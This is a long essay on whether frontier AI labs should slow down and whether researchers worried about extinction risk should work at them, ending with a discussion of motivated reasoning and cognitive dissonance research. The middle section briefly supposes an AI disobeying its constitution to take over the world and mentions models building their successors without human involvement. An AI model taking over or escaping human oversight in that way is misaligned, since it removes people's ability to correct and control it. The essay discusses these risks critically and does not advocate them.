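David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a similar objection in September. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they didn't want to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought product liability, which makes companies pay for harm caused by their products, already gave them a reason to be careful. He also told them to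 stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

The labs have some reason to worry about antitrust law, though. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers may well lose, but if public statements can lead to a lawsuit, a signed promise not to build something is riskier. Sacks can't fairly tell the labs to agree among themselves while treating their request for legal protection as a plot.

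Antitrust law is a much weaker excuse for what a lab does alone. It doesn't prevent Anthropic from waiting 60 days instead of 14, and Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for an exemption.

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while companies making many small custom models can't. He would be right about a law that covered every model, but Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, which few small companies could afford to train. A waiting period would also hurt the leading labs most, because it would give their competitors more time to catch up.

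Amodei has also rejected two protections that a company trying to capture its regulator would want. He says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes him, strongly agrees on both points. These positions are good evidence that the plan isn't mainly a scheme to protect Anthropic, although the details of any bill will matter more than an essay.

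In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. A leader can gain if everyone slows down equally, because its lead lasts longer. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. That is a reason to have people outside the labs write and enforce the rules, which is broadly what Amodei says he wants, and to distrust arrangements like the White House accord.

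In November a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that its organizers also cite Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all want Anthropic to do the same thing next. Anthropic could also be safer than its rivals and still not be safe. But the complaint shows that a lab faces public criticism for withdrawing a promise, and the prospect of that criticism is part of what makes such promises useful.

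### Can a lab ask to be stopped and keep going?

A lab that builds only because its rivals do is in a similar position to a fishing crew on a shared lake. The crew can support a catch limit for the whole lake and keep fishing until there is one, because if it stopped alone, the other boats would take the fish.

This also explains why Amodei recommends that every lab wait 60 to 90 days after each big advance but has adopted a wait of only 14 days for Anthropic. The Straits Times treats the gap as a sign of the competitive pressure on labs. When rivals are a few months apart, a lab that waits up to three months each time could soon fall behind, but it can manage two weeks. Anthropic needs a law only for the longer wait, because it has already adopted the shorter one.

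Competition excuses a lab only for going as fast as it must to stay in business. Anthropic says it competes so that it can influence its rivals, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that this still works to some extent, though less powerfully, when a company isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could fall a few months behind OpenAI, keep much of its influence, and do less to accelerate the field. Amodei may think the lost influence, revenue and research would matter more, but that is an empirical claim he would need to argue for before saying that competition forces Anthropic to go as fast as it does.

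Asking Congress for help is also less of a commitment than it sounds if Congress is unlikely to act. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry in September. Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a whole day to say hello. Someone who expects AI to surpass people at nearly everything by early 2028, and who thinks governments move this slowly, needs a plan for what to do if no law passes.

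Anthropic could make a conditional promise to wait 60 days if OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the same promise and let evaluators check it. Many treaties similarly take effect only when enough countries have ratified them. If the others refused, Anthropic would lose nothing, and everyone would know who had refused. OpenAI could do the same with its limits on superintelligence, which it says every frontier lab should be willing to accept. Labs might need the government to assure them that such promises are legal, but that would be a much smaller request than a new law.

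The evaluators would need to be free to report a broken promise publicly without the lab's approval. Sacks has questioned whether METR is independent enough. Letting a government agency choose the evaluators, or paying them from a common fund, would help address that concern.

A lab could also promise never to do certain things, whatever its rivals do. Full recursive self-improvement is a good candidate, because Amodei already thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". AI may be able to do it soon, evaluators inside the company could tell whether it was happening, and Anthropic could lose the race by refusing. But calling it ill-advised doesn't commit Anthropic to refusing. Anthropic would have to make the promise before a rival went first, because after that it could again argue that someone was doing it anyway.

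## Whether a worried researcher can work at a lab

Even if a lab ought to slow down, the people who work there may be right to stay. A fireworks factory in the middle of a town may be a terrible idea, but its fire safety officer probably prevents more deaths by staying than by resigning. Good organizations can have harmful jobs, too. A hospital saves lives, but an employee who hounds poor patients over unpaid bills may do more harm than good.

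Judging a lab means comparing the world with it to the world without it, but judging whether a particular person should work there means comparing what happens if they take the job with what happens if they decline and the lab, as it usually will, hires someone else. So a person can consistently think that Anthropic shouldn't exist but that they should work there, or that Anthropic makes the world safer but that they should turn down its offer.

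Many researchers are worried enough about AI for the choice of whether to work at a lab to matter. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent saw a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10 percent when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI.

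### Safety, capabilities and commercial jobs

Joe Carlsmith gives a useful rule of thumb in a footnote to his post about joining Anthropic. To a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the organization is already doing. If the organization does harm, so does the employee, unless their own work counteracts that harm.

The rule fits commercial jobs best. Salespeople and accountants help fund everything a lab does, including its safety team and its next model, so whether their work does good depends almost entirely on whether the lab does.

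Safety researchers are more like the fire officer. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until he resigned in February 2026. In a letter quoted by Gizmodo, he listed developing and deploying defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism among his achievements. Someone who thinks Anthropic should never have existed can still value those defenses.

Capabilities work is the hardest job for a worried researcher to defend, because it directly speeds up AI. Even someone who wants a careful lab at the frontier may think the lab should move more slowly, which is a reason not to help it go faster.

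A job's title doesn't always show which kind it is. Carlsmith's work on Claude's character is meant to make the model safer, but it also shapes a product that Anthropic sells. Managers can also change a job. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that a lab can order its safety researchers to do work they never agreed to do, and fire them if they refuse.

80,000 Hours, the careers organization, thinks that even a non-safety job at a lab can be the best next step for some people, partly for the skills and connections. It also advises taking "an enormous amount of care" before working for an organization that might do huge harm. Ellen complained that its job board listed jobs such as IT support and prompt engineering at the labs as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems, and that readers could click through to an application without seeing this advice.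 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs she had flagged because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original posting had. The complaint is fair about commercial jobs, because their value depends on whether the lab does good, and applicants should consider that before applying.

### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith knew the arguments against Anthropic unusually well when he moved there in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk and other causes, where he led a team that examined four hypotheses about AI. Someone there summarized them as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

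His double-digit estimate of the risk, his view that nobody has an adequate plan and his objection to private companies imposing such a danger all apply to Anthropic too. He thinks the company has "a serious chance" of causing or helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and he writes that everyone who works there should face this directly. He also thinks that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company now aiming for superintelligence would be allowed to build it.

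He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way he could help. Anthropic wanted him to help write Claude's constitution, which he considered an unprecedented technical and philosophical problem that suited his background. He had also written about frontier AI from a distance for years, and wanted to see how it worked in practice and what his own ideas about alignment had missed. He wasn't confident that Anthropic was the right place, but thought it plausible enough to try.

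An obvious objection to this job is that an AI that tries to take over the world will probably be disobeying its constitution, so a better constitution won't help. Building an AI that obeys the instruction "do not take over the world" is much harder than writing it. Carlsmith partly accepts this, but he thinks an AI could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly chosen instructions, as King Midas starved after getting his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. It may also be unclear whether an AI is obeying, and what the constitution says could affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

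He then answers more general objections to working at Anthropic.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Labs can do some useful things that few others can, such as studying the newest models, sharing evidence of danger and setting good examples for the industry, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. But he says whether Anthropic does more good than harm is "not a decisive crux" for him, because a person can do good at a harmful organization. He gives Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez as examples of people who seem to him to be right to work at Anthropic.

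Some people think it is wrong to join a seriously harmful project even if you would improve it. Carlsmith recognizes this as a separate question, but his answer is mainly a strong intuition that certain people he knows are doing the right thing. That gives readers who don't share the intuition little reason to change their minds.

One objection is that a worried researcher should work on slowing AI down from outside the labs. Carlsmith thinks the world needs both "capability restraint", meaning limits on how fast AI advances, and progress in making AI safe. A pause would mostly give people more time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. Carlsmith also says that people inside labs can help bring about restraint, for example by publishing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation.

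**Too many safety researchers already work at Anthropic.** He agrees that this is a problem, because researchers who work in one place may think alike, hesitate to criticize their employer and leave governments and non-profits short of experts. He thinks his particular job is better at Anthropic than elsewhere, but accepts that by working there he makes the problem worse.

**The job could limit what he says or change what he thinks.** Before he joined, he and Anthropic agreed that it would have to approve what he published about his work there. He could write freely about everything else if he made clear he was speaking only for himself. He also planned to keep in touch with people who see AI differently and to make sure he could afford to leave.

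He wrote the post partly to keep his joining Anthropic from making the company look safer than it is. He says he is much more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there, that he might push harder for regulation, and that he won't consider it his job to defend the company.

### When he would leave

Carlsmith says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wants to. If he concludes that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. But he thinks he is more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere than because he decides it is wrong to work for a company developing advanced AI.

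These conditions have the same weakness as Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. They depend on what Carlsmith comes to believe, and he doesn't say what would change his mind. He also thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race. In the first question on his post, Michael Dickens asked what conditions would make that a good idea. Carlsmith doesn't answer this in the post, or say whether he would resign if those conditions arose and Anthropic carried on.

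An individual can set a clear limit more easily than a company. Carlsmith could say, for instance, that he would resign if Anthropic let a model build its successor without human involvement. He wouldn't need an agreement with OpenAI to keep that promise, and his colleagues would know whether he had kept it.

### A case against his own decision?

Greg Colbourn, another commenter on Carlsmith's post, thought it read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Colbourn quoted long passages from it and found the objections much stronger than the answers. Colbourn thought Carlsmith was "tying himself in knots to justify taking the job" despite already knowing it was unconscionable.

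Richard Y Chappell replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about how strong the objections and answers were. Chappell was inclined to side with Carlsmith, and said he had no personal stake.

Chappell is right that Carlsmith isn't contradicting himself. Some of the passages Colbourn quotes are objections that Carlsmith raises to answer them. Many of the others are about what companies should be allowed to do, and a person can think that a company shouldn't be allowed to build superintelligence and still think that, while it is allowed, someone should try to make it behave better. Carlsmith's beliefs imply that he shouldn't work there only if we add a further premise, either that his joining makes the danger worse or that taking part is wrong whatever the effect.

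Colbourn then objected, more convincingly, that Carlsmith ignored the option of working *against* the labs, for instance by lobbying or negotiating for an international treaty, or by explaining the danger to the public. This isn't quite right, since Carlsmith discusses working for restraint from outside. He also says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that. Readers can therefore check whether his decision is consistent, but not whether it was his best option.

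### Why Coxon left and the others stayed

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Coxon, who was 27, had spent about three years in pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI. He gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, two months before any of it would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He still had equity in OpenAI.

Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build superintelligence themselves. He called entering this race "a hubristic gamble" that a private company shouldn't be able to start.

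Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's reply to Coxon, in which he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said Coxon was right about what people at Anthropic believe. He thought the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a post that developers could nudge AI towards better behavior but couldn't reliably align it. Their plan, insofar as they had one, was to make AI good enough at alignment to align its successors better than people can align today's models. He thought developers kept going partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed they were racing less responsible rivals. He also wrote that many employees "desperately want to slow down". He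 had signed the July letter calling for tools that would make this possible.

The man who left and the men who stayed agree that the danger is extreme and that nobody has solved alignment. Coxon and Marks also agree that development should slow down.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* argues that Coxon and Hubinger disagree about the race. On this reading, everyone at the labs thinks that if one lab stopped alone, the least worried developers would take the lead. Coxon decided that this wasn't a good enough reason to stay, and Hubinger decided that it was. But Hubinger didn't defend racing in his reply. Marks mentioned the race to explain why developers continue, but said he does his own job because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. He could have that reason even if he thought Anthropic was wrong to race.

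They seem to disagree about the narrower premise that, while the race lasts, their own work at a racing company does more good than harm. Marks and Hubinger work on safety, so they can believe this without approving of the race. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so this was much harder for him to believe.

A worried researcher deciding whether to quit can consider what would happen if everyone in the same position did. If every worried pretraining researcher quit, the labs would probably have to slow down until they could replace them, whereas if the worried safety researchers all quit, the labs could build much the same models with fewer people checking them. Coxon may therefore have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay.

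But their jobs don't explain everything. According to The Next Web, Coxon was leaving the industry rather than looking for a safety job at a lab. He told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would make labs cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought people sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead. Hubinger seems to trust Anthropic more. Both could be right, because a company that is trying its best may still cut corners when a rival is about to overtake it.

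Coxon also thought that trying to solve alignment in a hurry should require "extraordinary confidence" that there was no better path. He was more hopeful about agreements between American labs, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more likely. If he is right, the excuse for racing in the meantime is weaker.

Some of Coxon's critics tried to discredit him as a witness. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea that AI is about to wipe out humanity, but defends Coxon against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and how junior he was. Marcus thinks Coxon is well placed to report what people at the two labs believe, though some of Coxon's other claims are speculative or outside his expertise. That seems right, since a researcher can learn what colleagues fear within four months but would need longer to learn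 how a company behaves in a crisis.

### Would someone else do the job?

People who take jobs at labs often say that someone else would take the job if they didn't. One commenter on Ellen's post argued that the replacement would on average be less skilled and less motivated by safety. The commenter thought that even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking, since someone else would do the work about as well but wouldn't share the worried person's beliefs.

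Suppose a capabilities researcher would bring AGI forward by ten days over several years at a lab, and the next best candidate would bring it forward by nine. Taking the job would then bring AGI forward by only one day, and the researcher might well make up for that by arguing for caution. But if the next best candidate would bring AGI forward by only four days, taking the job would bring it forward by six, which is much harder to make up for. This argument for taking the job is therefore weakest for exceptional researchers, who are also the people the labs most want to hire.

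The argument also reduces the credit that safety researchers can claim. If someone else would have built nearly the same safeguard, the person who built it made little difference. A worried researcher can't assume that they are easy to replace when counting the harm they do but hard to replace when counting the good, unless they can explain the difference. Sometimes they can, since an engineer of ordinary skill who cares far more about safety than most might make a lab much more cautious without speeding it up much.

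The effect of turning down a job at a lab also depends on where the replacement comes from. If one careful researcher turns down Anthropic and another leaves a government testing agency to take the job, the agency loses someone it needed. If the replacement comes from a more reckless lab, turning the job down may even make the world a little safer.

Ellen objects to treating work at a lab as an individual decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending jobs at labs, a whole community might refuse those jobs, and outsiders would notice. Ellen would rather have "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs. This makes sense if a shortage of talent and trust would slow the labs down or lead governments to restrict them. If neither happened, the race would continue as before, but with less careful people running it.

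### Can one employee change a lab?

Sharma's record suggests that employees can make a practical difference, but they can also become discouraged. He wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Futurism described the letter as "painfully devoid of specifics". Without examples, readers can't tell whether Anthropic gave up an important safeguard or Sharma was describing the ordinary compromises of a busy company.

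The same commenter who defended capabilities jobs gave two reasons why a worried person might have more influence in such a job. Safety staff may not know about everything the lab is building. A warning of extinction is also harder to dismiss when it comes from an engineer who builds the models than from a safety researcher, whose job is to worry about such risks.

Coxon's resignation fits the second reason. In a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI over its neglect of safety reached about 6 million. But paddo thinks Coxon's warning spread mainly because people still working at the labs confirmed it. If so, its reach depended on colleagues who had stayed, and they might never have spoken so plainly if he hadn't left.

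Five days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo points out that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, whereas Amodei said that pacing didn't mean halting training. paddo's conclusion that Amodei's agreement "changed nothing" was premature, since Anthropic's pretraining delay came later, in November. Outsiders can't tell how much Coxon influenced the delay, and the July letter, which Nolan says more than 1,300 employees had signed by September, may have mattered more.

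The case for influence from inside is strongest for people who can name a decision they expect to affect. For example, a researcher who runs the tests a model must pass before release can expect to affect whether it is released. Someone who takes a sales job in the hope of eventually influencing the chief executive has no specific decision in mind, and should assume that the job's main effect will be to increase sales.

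### Lending the lab a good name

Ellen calls another problem "safety-washing". A lab that employs well-known safety researchers looks responsible, which can help it recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, win over politicians and attract customers. A researcher could do excellent safety work and still do more harm than good if their reputation persuaded enough talented people to join the lab and speed up its work.

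Carlsmith's disclaimers only partly solve this. Far more people will hear that a philosopher known for writing about AI risk works at Anthropic than will read his long post about his doubts. Still, employees can control how much credibility they lend their lab, and they lend a lot if all their public statements are favorable. Hubinger's reply to Coxon probably did more to alarm the public than to reassure it, and people paid attention because of his job. Axios wrote that it would be reckless not to take the warnings seriously, given that people at the labs see models before anyone else.

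An employee can do this only if the lab lets them speak. Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he says he signed an agreement not to disparage the company and to keep the agreement secret, in return for a cash payment. He later thought he had undervalued his ability to speak freely, and Anthropic released him from the agreement when he asked. Carlsmith says Anthropic was wrong to use such agreements, and that it has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

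Hubinger and Marks show that Anthropic's employees could criticize its position very publicly in September 2026, though Marks said he wasn't speaking for the company. But criticism that agrees with the chief executive is fairly safe. A better test would be an employee saying publicly that a particular model was too dangerous to release, just before Anthropic released it.

Leaving a lab doesn't remove every limit on what a researcher can say. Former employees can usually give opinions more freely, but they still have to keep the company's secrets, and they gradually lose touch with what is happening there. A worried researcher should therefore do as Carlsmith did and settle what they may say before they join, while the company is still trying to hire them.

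### Good employees, bad company

A company can behave irresponsibly even if all its employees are responsible people. Suppose 200 engineers at a lab think a training run should wait three months. If one refuses to work on it, a colleague takes over, the run starts a day late and the objector may be out of a job. Each engineer reasonably decides that a one-day delay isn't worth risking their job. The run then starts on time, although everyone working on it thought it should wait. If all 200 had refused, the lab couldn't have started it.

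Resignations can make this worse, because when the most worried people leave one at a time, those who remain are less likely to object the next time. The commenter below Ellen's post feared a lab full of people "carefully self-selected" not to care. This risk is a good reason for some worried people to stay, but only if they object. An employee who stays to argue for caution, but then keeps quiet to avoid losing the job, has the same effect on the company as one who was never worried.

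In his final post, Coxon asked whether other employees should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan interpreted the post as a call for them to follow Coxon's lead, but Coxon didn't ask them to resign. Employees can call for different conditions without leaving, and it works better if they do it together.

The July letter was a start, but it was only a request. Employees could go further and promise not to work on a certain kind of training run if enough of their colleagues promised the same. Nobody would have to take the risk alone, and a lab would find it hard to replace so many specialists at once. But if Coxon is right that people at Anthropic understand the stakes better than people at OpenAI, Anthropic's staff would be more likely to sign, and the promise would slow the more worried lab while its rival carried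 on. To avoid this, the promise would have to cover several labs. According to Nolan, senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic signed the July letter.

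## How working on AGI can shape what people believe about it

Anyone deciding whether to sign such a promise has to judge how dangerous AGI is, how soon it will arrive and whether their own lab is safer than the others. Nobody can measure these things, and people working on AGI have reasons to want particular answers. If the danger is great and their lab adds to it, they have spent years doing harm and may have to give up their colleagues, their income and a fascinating job.

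Critics worry about self-justification, which means adopting or keeping a belief because it makes one's own conduct look right, not because the evidence supports it. Unlike someone who deliberately hypes AGI, a self-justifying person is sincere, so showing that lab leaders believe what they say doesn't address this worry.

### Convenient beliefs

Researchers can justify building AGI to themselves by deciding that the risk is small, or that AGI is inevitable and so their work does no extra harm. They can also decide that their own lab is the safest, so helping it get ahead protects everyone. Believing that AGI is near can also make an ordinary engineering job seem like one of the most important in history.

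These beliefs don't fit together easily. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, one lab's work matters less. A short timeline makes the work more important but leaves less time to make AGI safe, so someone who wanted only to feel comfortable might prefer to think AGI is decades away. A safety researcher has a motive to believe the risk is large, though not so large that safety research is hopeless. Calling a belief convenient explains nothing if a critic could say the same of any belief. The charge is useful only if the critic can say in advance which belief a person would hate to give up, and why.

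Small biases can still lead to a bad decision if they all favor the same conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has a 30 percent chance of building AGI first, and that the risk of catastrophe is 16 percent if it does, compared with 20 percent if a rival does. By competing, the lab removes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of risk. If it also speeds up the race enough to add 2 points, it should stay out. Now suppose its leaders err slightly in the lab's favor on every estimate. They put their chance of winning at 35 percent, their own risk at 14, their rivals' at 22 and the effect of the speed-up at 1.5 points. By their figures, competing removes 2.8 points and adds only 1.5, so they compete. None of these errors is big enough for a colleague to be sure it is an error.

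### Reading the evidence as a partisan

People often look hard for flaws in unwelcome arguments and accept welcome ones quickly, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. This is more common than choosing to believe what suits them, which people can seldom do. Some of the best evidence for motivated reasoning comes from a simulated negotiation over a real lawsuit.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which two people read the same 27 pages of testimony about a road accident in Texas. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before bargaining, each guessed what a real judge who had read the same material had awarded, and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), they earned a bonus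 if their guess was within $5,000 of the judge's award, which was $30,560. They also paid legal fees for every five minutes they failed to agree, so they had good reasons to be accurate.

Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony. Others learned only after they had read it and made their guesses. The researchers expected more failed negotiations in the first group, because they thought it would be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. Negotiations did fail more often in that group, which showed that the bias helped cause the failures.

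Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that across their experiments with this case, the "motorcyclists" guessed awards almost twice as high as the "drivers" did. To test a way of removing this bias, they had 98 business students bargain over the case for points towards a course grade. In the ordinary pairs, the motorcyclist's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the driver's, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. In the other pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap in those pairs was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero with so few pairs, and only 4 percent failed to settle.

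Telling people about the bias didn't help. In earlier work by the same researchers, people who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

These students had no careers at stake and had been on their side for less than an hour, so it would be surprising if lab employees were immune to the same bias. But the experiments can't show how biased lab employees are, because the researchers assigned roles at random, whereas people choose to work at a lab, often because of what they already believe. Real lawyers also tend to be too optimistic about their own side's chances, and it is hard to tell how much of that optimism comes from the job and how much from lawyers picking the side they agree with.

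The order of events may matter for labs too. Someone who studied the risks of AI as a student and later joined a lab is like the participants who read the testimony before learning their role, while someone who first thought about those risks after joining is like the participants who already knew their role. Labs also differ from lawsuits in that a judge tells the overconfident side it was wrong, but nobody can yet tell a lab that its estimate of extinction risk was 10 percentage points too low.

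Having a good excuse also seems to matter. In *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin gave people tasks at which they succeeded or failed, then math problems on which they could cheat. People who rated the task they had done well on as more important were more likely to cheat, but only when they could pass the cheating off as unintentional. The researchers took this as evidence that self-serving people deceive themselves as well as others. If so, the best-reasoned defenses of building AGI, even if they are true, are also the most useful to someone who wants to build it for other reasons.

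### The $1 lie and the $20 lie

People may also change a belief because it clashes with something they have already done. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a clash cognitive dissonance. The most famous experiment on it is by Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. (This is the psychologist J. Merrill Carlsmith, not the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.)

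Researchers had 71 male students at Stanford spend an hour on tasks designed to be boring. For half an hour, each student put spools on a tray, emptied it and filled it again. For another half hour, he turned 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told most of the students that the assistant who usually told people the tasks were fun hadn't come, and offered some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant instead. That participant, a woman waiting outside, actually worked for the researchers. A control group did the tasks but didn't have to tell anyone they were fun.

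Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5. The control group's average was −0.45. The students who had lied for $20 averaged almost the same, −0.05, while those who had lied for $1 averaged +1.35.

According to the theory, $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so the students who were paid that much could go on thinking the tasks were dull. A dollar wasn't enough, so the students who got $1 felt better if they decided that what they had said was true.

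The 1959 result suggests that large salaries are less likely than small ones to persuade lab employees that AGI is safe, although people sometimes cite this research to suggest the opposite. An engineer who earns a fortune can explain the job by the money and keep a low opinion of the project. Someone who took a pay cut to join a lab because it promised to be careful has a stronger need to believe that it is careful. This is uncertain, though, because a highly paid engineer might feel the discomfort too. A payment of $20 may justify a small lie about spools, but few people would think any salary justifies a risk of human extinction.

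The experiment was also small, with only 20 students in each group after the researchers excluded 11 for reasons such as suspecting the real purpose, refusing the money or telling the woman the truth. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* that excluding people who refuse can make the theory look better than it is, because those with the strongest opinions are the most likely to refuse and the least likely to change their minds.

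Vaidis and colleagues tested a related design in a much larger study of 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Two groups of students wrote arguments for a university policy that students generally disliked, usually higher tuition. Instead of varying pay, the researchers reminded one group that they could refuse and simply told the other to write. A third group wrote about something neutral.

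According to the theory, students who knew they could refuse should have changed their minds more, because they couldn't blame anyone else for what they wrote. They did feel freer, but their opinion of the policy was almost the same as that of students who had no choice. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. However, students who had freely argued for the policy liked it 0.26 standard deviations more than those who had written about something neutral. The effect is small but clear in a study of this size.

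According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers thinks this second result tends to support the core of the theory. I am less sure, because among the students who argued freely for the policy, those who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted liked it less, which is odd if people change their minds to relieve discomfort. Perhaps people who have to argue for something just think of some good arguments and are persuaded by them.

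*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes how this could happen at work. An auditor tells a client to keep her firm because she can help it succeed. When she later has to report on whether the client is likely to stay in business, her earlier reasons for optimism come to mind more easily than reasons for doubt. Lab employees who recruit colleagues, brief politicians or write about the company's strategy are in a similar position. On this evidence, it may not matter much whether they volunteered. But we can't predict the effect of years of speaking for a lab from a modest change of opinion after a single essay about tuition.

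### Pay, equity and colleagues

Money could still bias people in another way. The students got their $20 whatever they told the interviewer about the tasks, but equity is worth more if the company grows, and employees usually have to stay for some time before they own it. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in shares that will vest over the next two years. If she concludes that the lab should stop, she has to choose between her conclusion and the money. She is more like the motorcyclist in the lawsuit than the student with the spools. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity, so people don't always choose the money, but his case doesn't show how many others found reasons to stay.

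Even a perfectly selfish employee of an AI lab should be cautious, because shares in the lab would be worthless if it killed everyone. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the cynical explanation that an engineer may expect everyone to die whatever he does, and so choose to enjoy a six- or seven-figure salary and the company of important people until then. The institute thinks there is some truth in this but that it explains only a little of the labs' behavior.

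Opinion at a lab can also become one-sided without anyone there changing their mind. Suppose 500 engineers think the risk from AI is low and 500 think it is high. If 10 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second join a lab, it has 50 engineers who think the risk is low and 10 who think it is high. The first group is then five-sixths of the lab's engineers, though it was only half of the people the lab could have hired. The imbalance doesn't depend on anyone reasoning badly, so better reasoning by each employee wouldn't fix it.

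The Institute thinks something like this happened with the labs' founders. In 2015, people who took the end of the world seriously got puzzled looks, while those who could talk about it and still sound excited found it easier to get attention and money. It says the people who founded OpenAI were not those who expected aligning superintelligence to be difficult in the way rocket launches are. The Institute had spoken to many of the future founders beforehand, so its account draws on some firsthand knowledge. But its claim that people who "genuinely understood" the threat didn't start AI companies is nearly true by definition, because no founder could be a counterexample if anyone who starts a lab must have misunderstood the threat.

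Several lab employees publicly put the chance of extinction above 10 percent, so selection hasn't kept frightened people out of the labs. It may instead favor people who think working at a lab is the right response to their fear. That belief matters more here because it is the one a worried outsider would question.

People who join an AGI lab mostly hear from others who made the same choice. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi in June 2026 that AI researchers in San Francisco live in "very insular communities". She said they are excited about a future of endless leisure and very long lives, and don't realize that many other people find it unappealing. She also thinks "doomer" has become an insult that makes caution look timid, and that this steers impressionable young people away from safety work, although technical safety research has suffered less. If 50 colleagues agree that their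 lab is the careful one, a new employee may treat this as 50 independent opinions, even though the colleagues may all have got the view from the same few essays and lunches.

### Getting used to the danger

The Institute's own explanation gives more weight to habit. In the 1950s, anesthesia killed 1 to 10 of every 10,000 patients who had it, and the rate stayed about the same for more than two decades. Doctors had studied the rate extensively, but it looked good by the standards of medicine, so they treated each death as an unpreventable tragedy. In the 1980s, simple rules for monitoring patients cut the death rate by a factor of 100.

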